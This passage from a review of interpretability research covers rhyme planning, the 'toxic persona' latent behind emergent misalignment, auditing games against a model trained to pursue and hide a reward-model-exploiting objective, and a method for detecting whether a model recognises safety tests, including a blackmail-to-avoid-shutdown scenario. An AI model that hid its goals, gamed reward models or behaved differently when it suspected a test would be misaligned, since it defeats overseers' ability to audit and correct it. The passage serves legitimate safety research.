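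This is strong evidence for a mechanism. The latents were active in the ordinary run, so the intervention, unlike the parasite features, did not depend on a normally inactive direction. The researchers also named and grouped the latents before measuring any effects. They warn that some agreement between the graph and the intervention is automatic, because their procedure holds the earlier layers at the altered values. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

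The search worked in the rabbit example but often failed on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned. Across all the topics in the paper, they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

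Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic later repeated part of the experiment with a different proxy in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. In the description for the newline, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", then put the resulting activation into Claude 3.5 Haiku, which consistently produced "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. A gentler method, which added the difference between the edited and unedited versions, changed the rhyme about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention may partly have promoted the word "mouse" in general, because the edited description contained it.

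Tests by other researchers show that the mechanism does not extend to all language models. Jacopin looked for it in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available transcoders. When he steered at the newline and let the models write the next line, the injected word usually appeared immediately and the rhyme stayed the same. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines.

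The transcoders could have caused that failure. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for them, so he picked latents by the words they promote, which may miss latents that represent a plan. He therefore ran another test without any trained proxy. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The activations at the newline did differ between the paired poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model made little or no use of it for the next rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation.

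Results from larger open models are mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a rhyming circuit in which the models begin the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line as they near the end of the second. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, but steering at the newline worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So planning at the newline is probably not unique to Claude, but researchers have to check for it in each model.

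Simpler methods could probably have found the rhyme plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku if somebody had thought to look for it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) searches for rhyme plans with probes and activation swaps, and distinguishes positions where a probe can decode the coming rhyme from positions where a swap changes it. A couplet has few tokens, so testing every position takes little work. The attribution graph was useful mainly because Lindsey and colleagues were expecting something else.

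### The toxic persona

The second search began with a behaviour that nobody had predicted. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it a little further on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and tried to find out what had changed inside the model.

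They already had 44 prompts that brought out the behaviour and an automatic grader that could recognise it. They did not know which concepts the fine-tuning had affected. To find them, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on the original GPT-4o base model. For each latent $j$ they calculated

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the latent's average activation on the 44 prompts, after and before fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each. Of these they kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted the steering strength for each one so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten strongest.

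The latent with the greatest effect had ranked tenth in the first list. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and, in chats, on prompts that told the model to play a character without restraints. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

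These effects are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers selected the ten latents by the same score they then reported. But they also found evidence that they hadn't used in the selection. When they added the toxic persona direction to the original model, its loss fell on all the datasets of bad advice and rose on almost all the datasets of good advice. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the direction because a model that leans towards a toxic character predicts such advice better. The latent also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

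Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case because they knew the misbehaviour in advance and could reproduce it. To see how much that knowledge had helped, they repeated the first ranking with the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. They did not try the steering stage without the known behaviour. Someone who didn't know what was wrong with the model could still have found the toxic persona latent, but only by reading dozens of descriptions and guessing which ones mattered.

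A simpler method also found a direction that controls the behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that Anna Soligo and colleagues took the difference in means between a misaligned model's bad and good answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models improved them. The direction comes without a description, whereas the dictionary suggested that the model had taken on a character. But researchers could also have got that idea from models' written reasoning. OpenAI rewarded some reasoning models for bad answers, and a few of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

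### Does the persona explain the misalignment?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search on four open models in August 2026 (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out.

Most of the latents with the largest changes had no obvious connection to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions and picked 126 that seemed relevant, 25 of which produced misalignment when steered. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How much a latent had changed did not predict how well it worked for steering. As a control, they steered three of the models with latents drawn at random from the same lists. Those latents produced misaligned answers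 0.2% of the time or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents chosen by description.

The comparison shows that reading the descriptions helped. It is less surprising that a latent described as a harmful jailbreak persona makes a model say harmful things. Testing whether removing such a latent from a misaligned model reverses its misalignment is more informative about the mechanism, and those results were mixed. Removing one latent in Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment to around 1% in every field, but the latents that were best at producing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably reverse it across fields.

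Vetter and colleagues also asked where the latents came from. They searched a million web pages, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data, and collected the 1,000 pages that most activated each of 23 latents. Many of these pages were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them made the corresponding latent more active in 21 of the 23 cases, so one might expect the fine-tuning to make the models misaligned too.

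It did not. For three of the latents, the researchers also turned human-written pages into questions and answers, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. These raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.4%, with slightly under 10% of answers incoherent. New questions and answers based on random web pages raised it to only 4.0%. The content of the pages therefore matters, but so does something about the form, perhaps the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text.

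The toxic persona is therefore more than a lead, since several groups have found directions that were already in the model and can both cause and reduce the behaviour. But a full account of the mechanism would also have to explain why only some of the training that strengthens such a direction makes a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the model's role as an assistant, but they have not yet tested this.

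### A planted objective

In these two searches, the researchers had to decide for themselves whether they had found the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this in a 2025 experiment by training a hidden objective into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then challenged teams who did not know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective was to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. A team therefore had to discover that the model was pursuing high scores, not only notice that it added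 chocolate to recipes.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Wang and colleagues note that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. This doesn't establish whether the autoencoders revealed something inside the model or only helped the teams find relevant training documents.

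A later version of the game, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, suggests that the dictionary's usefulness depended on the documents. They replaced the human teams with an automated agent, a language model that questions the target and uses interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could win with a dictionary trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the dictionary's training data left out the invented documents. They worry that a dictionary trained on the documents may work as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. Another possible explanation is that the dictionary trained without them missed a feature that was rare in its training text, as dictionaries tend to. In either case, an auditor who lacks the relevant data would get little help.

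Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again in 2026 with a newer agent and a dictionary trained only on general text. The dictionary did not reliably raise the agent's success rate with any combination of tools. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none that clearly represented errors in reward models.

Ordinary text search did much better. When the agent could search only the data from the target's first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could search all the training data. It seemed to assume that misbehaviour starts in the later stages, and spent most of its effort there.

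The teams in the original game found the model's hidden objective, and Marks and colleagues could confirm it because they had trained it into the model. The teams also traced the objective to the training documents it came from, but they found only leads about the mechanisms by which the model pursues it.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder might help when there are no incriminating documents to find. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

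$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{x}))\|_2^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, except that the bottleneck consists of words instead of a few active latents, so nobody has to name the latents afterwards.

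This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by another Claude model, which read a piece of text and listed what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of it. After this preparation the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they explained 60% to 80%.

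The two parts might develop a private code in which words no longer have their usual meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the passages, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of such a code so far.

### Results in the auditing game

In the 2026 game, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's general-audience summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

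The result is impressive because the autoencoder's own training text did not contain the invented documents. But its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, which had learned those documents, so what it wrote about reward models might have come from the activation or from that earlier learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training taught the verbaliser to express the altered model's hidden knowledge. An auditor may not mind which explanation is right, but it matters for a claim about what the activation represents. One test would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it still wrote about biased reward models, the activations could not be the source.

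The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, since earlier work on the same model had already located a latent for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained at a later layer often described individual quirks but did not mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules had undervalued, and checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier versions of the game.

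### Does the model know it is being tested?

Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, to look for signs that the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but chose not to. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

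To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model grade the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a response if at least one description indicated it. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users.

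These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If a share $r$ of descriptions indicates awareness, and they are spread independently across responses, the share of responses that count as aware is

$$1 - (1-r)^{50}.$$

A result of 26% then requires only about 0.6% of descriptions to indicate awareness. The researchers advise using the figures to compare tests, not as the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

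Nobody can directly observe what the model represents about its situation, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose on all six evaluations when they steered the model with a direction for being tested, and fell when they steered the other way. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

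This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track a representation of being tested, but it does not establish that the representation changes how the model behaves in those tests. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also detect awareness, but they worry that a model might answer dishonestly or work out the answer only when asked.

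### False statements and useful leads

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain plainly false statements. For the rhyme about the carrot, one passage quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. For a text on Korean history, the description included a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than those about specific details, and that statements repeated at several tokens were more reliable. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

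The researchers could check these statements against the original text. They have no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning, which auditors care about most. An SAE's encoder is a simple calculation on the activation, whereas the verbaliser is a whole language model that can add plausible guesses. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. This is sensible, but because each activation produces several hundred tokens of text, it also gives readers more freedom to find the theme they expect.

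The best results came when the researchers used a description as a lead and then checked it another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. That makes the explanation very plausible, though retraining the model without those examples would test it more directly. A program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its answer would also have found them, but somebody would first have had to think of looking for mismatches.

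In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

The researchers also tried to alter one of the model's beliefs. They told the model it would earn a reward for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. It usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description, turned the result back into a steering direction, and applied it at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence than the mouse rhyme because the edit did not contain the answer. But the behaviour was fragile,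 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Planted targets and published successes

These cases probably make open-ended search look more reliable than it is. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample and report how often their graphs gave insight, but the studies of language switching and tool calls include no count of the suspicions that led nowhere. Without that count, readers cannot tell how much to trust the next plausible description.

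Planted targets solve part of this problem, because researchers can count the failures as well as the successes. A list of case studies could not have produced the sobering figure of 12% to 15%. But a planted objective differs from what a real auditor may face, because it certainly exists, it has a single root cause, and in this game somebody had written it down in English before the model learned it. A fault that arose gradually from many kinds of training might be much harder to put into words. On the other hand, Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its objective, and some real faults may be easier to find because nobody trained the model to hide them.

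A game in which the model always has a hidden objective also cannot show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, that an auditor correctly identifies it 14% of the time, and that she wrongly reports one in 5% of harmless models. The share of her reports that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.14}{0.1 \times 0.14 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 24\%.$$

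With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the share would be about 76%. We therefore can't tell from the success rate in the game whether an auditor is usually right. Including some unaltered models in the game, without telling the auditors which they are, would make it possible to tell.

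## Can a causal model be discovered instead of proposed?

Researchers can learn a causal model from a network's activations without proposing one first, but the method depends on strong assumptions, and the evidence for it comes from simulations and very small networks. They want such a method because they can only test a model that someone can write down. An alignment map can check whether a network adds by the schoolbook method because people know that method. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that nobody can write down a candidate for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Even for familiar tasks, testing candidates one at a time is slow, and the right one may not be among them.

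Several groups have taken a smaller step, which is to start with a proposed model and use its failures to improve it.

### Revising a model that partly fits

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% is hard to interpret because the network may follow the proposed algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest, or it may follow a different algorithm that often gives the same answers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) faced this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* with GPT-2 small, an open language model from OpenAI, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers between 1 and 10.

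Pîslar and colleagues wrote down seven candidates, each with one internal variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in all 12 of the model's layers. The search could align the three separate numbers with high accuracy up to layer 4, but by layer 11 it could align only the total. In the layers between, every candidate except the total fitted only partly. The total fitted perfectly in every layer, but they call that candidate trivial because the total is simply the answer.

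Their solution was to let different candidates explain different inputs. For each candidate, a program recorded which swaps between pairs of inputs gave the predicted answer. It then collected the largest group of inputs it could find within which swaps succeeded at a chosen rate, assigned that group to the candidate, and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over went to the trivial candidate. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of the combined hypothesis as

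$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial candidate}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

A second task, evaluating short logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single candidates explained at most half of the inputs, while two of the combinations explained 75% and 88%.

Part of this improvement is guaranteed because the procedure begins with the largest group that any single candidate can explain, and adding candidates can only increase the total. The procedure also uses the same swaps to form the groups and to compute the score. A combination is therefore more convincing if someone can say what the inputs in each group have in common and predict which group a new input will belong to.

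Li, Tan and colleagues add that step in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They connect two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted answers, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict an unseen input's group from either hand-labelled properties or dictionary latents.

Their clearest example is another version of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. Their first hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a place in layer 7 where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

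A short calculation suggests why. Suppose this place stores only $r$. After a swap, the network combines $r$ from the source input with "$p$ and $q$" from the base input. Its answer matches the prediction whenever the source's $r$ is true. If $r$ is false, the answer matches only when "$p$ and $q$" has the same truth value in both inputs. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are independent and each is true half the time, the expected IIA is

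$$\frac12 + \frac12\left[\left(\frac14\right)^2 + \left(\frac34\right)^2\right] = \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.81,$$

which is close to the observed value. The groups told the same story. "$p$ and $q$" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other, so Li, Tan and colleagues added it to the hypothesis as a new variable. When they repeated the procedure at an earlier place that partly matched the new variable, the inputs divided according to $p$. In two rounds they had gone from a hypothesis with no internal structure to the full formula.

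Li, Tan and colleagues somewhat overstate this result when they describe it as recovering the hypothesis from scratch. They knew the formula and had labels for $p$, $q$ and $r$, so they could easily recognise what distinguished the groups. They acknowledge that the method works within a task and candidate that a person has specified, and compare it to a structured search over programs.

A group is good evidence for a hypothesis only if it contains inputs with different answers. Whenever "$p$ and $q$" is true, the answer is true, so swaps within that group would succeed even if they changed nothing. The same problem affects an experiment in which Li, Tan and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between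 two English-speaking cities should have no effect, so those successes are no evidence that the variable works. Li, Tan and colleagues rightly treat the case as a failed alignment.

Their experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct passes that test. They gave the model ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and asked it who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. The method separated statements near the beginning and end of the list, where the hypothesis held, from those in the middle, where it failed. The hypothesis had an IIA of 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on position, and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier that used dictionary latents. Earlier researchers had found the difference between the middle and the ends by inspecting each position. The new method found it without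 that inspection, but nobody has yet used it to form a better hypothesis about the statements in the middle.

HyperDAS (Sun et al., 2025) automates the search for where a network stores a concept, but a person still has to name the concept. A language model could also propose the candidates. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez, proposes a system in which an expert objects to a model's answer and an automated agent turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals.

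### Learning the variables from activations

Saulus and colleagues try to do without a candidate causal model. According to their review, most earlier methods for learning how a network maps onto a causal model needed data from both, so researchers had to have the causal model already. Their own method uses only activations from the network, including some recorded during interventions.

They treat each neuron as a variable and record direct influences in a table $A$, where $A_{ij} = 1$ if neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$. They assume that these influences pass through a small number of hidden *factors*, each of which summarises some neurons and drives others. The factors are the variables of the causal model to be discovered. A table $Q$ records which neurons feed each factor, and a table $R$ records which neurons each factor drives. Neuron $i$ then influences neuron $j$ if at least one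 factor connects them:

$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m} \left(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of factors, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". If $m$ is smaller than the number of neurons, $A$ has low Boolean rank.

Take three early neurons, three later ones and two factors. The first early neuron feeds only factor 1, the second feeds both, and the third feeds only factor 2. Factor 1 drives the first and second later neurons, and factor 2 drives the second and third. With early neurons as rows and later neurons as columns, the part of $A$ that connects them is

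$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \diamond \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the formula above, $\diamond$ is the Boolean product. The centre entry is 1, although ordinary multiplication would make it 2, because it records only whether a connection exists.

The harder task is to start with the table on the right and work out the two on the left. Saulus and colleagues make this possible with the *anchor assumption*, which requires every factor to have at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor (an in-anchor), and at least one neuron that it alone drives (an out-anchor). In the example, the first and third early neurons are in-anchors. Their rows, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), are copies of the connections from the two factors. The second row contains both of the others, so it must belong to a neuron that feeds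 both factors. The columns identify the out-anchors in the same way. Nobody has to know beforehand which neurons are anchors, because anchors always have the smallest rows and columns, those that contain no other nonzero pattern.

Some tables have no solution of this kind. Saulus and colleagues give the example of

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

It needs three factors. No row contains another, so each early neuron would have to be the in-anchor of its own factor, and each factor would drive two later neurons. Every later neuron would then depend on two factors, which leaves no out-anchors.

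### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem says that if the network really has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it. Let $i$ be an intervention that holds some neurons at fixed values, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding change to the causal model, and $\tau$ the rule that computes the factors from the neurons. Then

$$\tau(\text{network under } i) = \text{causal model under } \omega(i).$$

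Intervening on the neurons and then computing the factors gives the same result as changing the causal model directly. In the example, suppose the first later neuron also fed a third factor. Factor 1 would then influence factor 3 through that neuron, and holding the neuron fixed would remove this influence from the causal model.

Other theorems concern identifiability. A result by Romain Lopez and colleagues, whose method Saulus and colleagues build on, implies that the data determine $A$ if at least two neurons feed each factor. This also requires some standard assumptions of causal discovery, including that no unmeasured variable influences several of the neurons and that influences do not cancel out. Given $A$ and the anchor assumption, $Q$ and $R$ are unique except for how the factors are numbered.

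The values of the factors are less certain. A factor that stores a carry as 0 or 1 has the same effects as one that stores it as 5 or 3, provided that the neurons it drives respond to 5 as they would have to 0, and to 3 as they would have to 1. Any reversible relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well. If the factors depend linearly on the neurons, or the neurons on the factors, only changes of scale and offset remain possible. The theory therefore still faces the non-linear representation dilemma, although anchors prevent the relabelling from mixing different factors.

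In practice, a program adjusts the connections and the formulas together to predict each neuron's activation from the factors that drive it. It also penalises cycles, missing anchors and too many connections. The researcher has to choose the number of factors, which the theory assumes she knows.

### Simulations and divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They matched each true factor with a learned one and calculated the average correlation. In the 13 settings where a correlation of 1 is theoretically possible, the average was 0.83. Correlated mixtures of factors can also score well, so they rotated the factors at random for comparison. They report this comparison for six settings in the main text, where scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 before rotation and from 0.58 to 0.70 after. The method therefore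 usually recovered separate factors, but in the weakest setting it did only slightly better than a mixture.

In these simulations, the researchers generated every system with anchors and gave the program the correct number of factors, so the results show only whether it can find the factors when both assumptions hold.

To test real networks, the researchers trained five small ones to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person might do this task by checking that the last digit is even and that the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. The researchers recorded activations in ordinary runs and in runs where they replaced one neuron's value with its value from another input. They fitted two or three factors, then compared these with the concepts they expected and with irrelevant ones, such as divisibility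 by 7. For the comparison, they used both ordinary correlation and a measure that also detects nonlinear relations.

| Concept | Best correlation with a factor | Best flexible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
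| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The method consistently found a factor related to evenness without being told to look for one. The evidence for the rest of the expected algorithm is weak. Only even numbers are divisible by 6, so evenness correlates with divisibility by 6 at about 0.45. A factor that correlated with evenness at 0.80 and contained no other information would correlate with divisibility by 6 at about 0.36, almost exactly the value in the table. The flexible measure does suggest that the factors contain some information about divisibility by 3, but the sum of the digits scored hardly better than divisibility by 5.

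Saulus and colleagues say that the low scores are hard to interpret because the networks may use a different strategy, perhaps one that works only up to a million. A method for discovering unfamiliar mechanisms is hard to check on a task where people already expect a particular one. They recommend steering experiments for future work, which would change a factor and test whether the network's answer changes as the learned causal model predicts. Until someone runs these experiments, the evenness factor remains a promising hypothesis about these networks.

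### From 96 neurons to a language model

Some of the assumptions are doubtful even for the small networks. The assumption of no unmeasured common causes seems to fail, because the neurons in the first hidden layer all depend on the same digits, which are not among the 96 variables. Every neuron also connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the full graph has a trivial solution with one factor between each pair of neighbouring layers, which reveals nothing about the algorithm. The program instead looks for a much sparser graph that still predicts the activations well. This is sensible, but the uniqueness theorem is about the true graph and doesn't guarantee that a sparse approximation is unique.

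Applying the method to a large language model would require further assumptions that these experiments don't test. The model's computation would have to pass through a manageable number of factors, and somebody would have to estimate that number. Each factor would also need anchors. Saulus and colleagues think it plausible that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept, but single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary latents might be better anchors, but any feature that influenced several latents and was missing from the dictionary would be an unmeasured common cause. The experiments also involved intervening on all 96 neurons one at a time and fitting dozens of versions of the factors, and the researchers say larger models will need more scalable ways to do the fitting.

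### Stating the assumptions

Saulus and colleagues at least number their assumptions, so readers can dispute them individually. In May 2026, Lin and Liu argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that everyone who makes causal claims about a network should state their identification assumptions, as economists routinely do. These are the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal claim over its rivals.

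The table lists assumptions for four kinds of method, along with the usual evidence for each. That evidence can look good even if some of the assumptions are false. Activation patching, the first method listed, relies on swaps like those in interchange interventions.

| Method | Assumptions behind a causal claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen parts include every causal pathway; the replacement does not activate a dormant one; the output measure captures the behaviour of interest | Change in output |
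| Sparse autoencoders | Latents match the network's own features, cannot be divided further, stand for one concept each, and include every feature that matters | Change in behaviour when a latent is activated |
| Alignment maps | The match with the algorithm holds under intervention; training found a real alignment and not an artefact | IIA |
| Probing with deletion | The concept occupies a few neurons or a small subspace; deletion removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | Drop in performance |

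Lin and Liu chose ten papers to cover these methods, not at random, and one person read them to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five treated a score such as IIA as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so partly. The remaining two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

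In a larger audit, two coders independently reviewed 30 papers. They again found no section on identification assumptions, but this is almost no evidence of a gap, because they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract could hardly contain such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers seemed to substitute a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten papers read more fully are better evidence of a gap, though they can't show how common it is.

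Lin and Liu's argument applies equally to testing and discovery, and it doesn't depend on these counts. A researcher who proposed the carry and one who found it in a dictionary would both need to assume that their intervention changes the carry and nothing else that affects the answer. A discovery method still needs assumptions, even though it starts without a hypothesis. Saulus and colleagues replace the proposed algorithm with assumptions about anchors and the number of factors, and these assumptions also limit what they can find.

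Under the proposed rule, authors should say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu also answer three objections. One is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Another is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that authors may use any causal framework they like, since their interventions already depend on assumptions.

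The last objection is that authors would paste in standard lists without thinking about them. This seems the most serious, because a list can be complete without showing which assumptions are likely to fail. Lin and Liu suggest that conferences tell reviewers how to recognise perfunctory lists, but the requirement to test an assumption would probably help more. For the divisibility networks, researchers could refit the model with four or five factors and check whether the evenness factor remains. If it split or disappeared, the discovery would depend on the number of factors, which someone had to guess.
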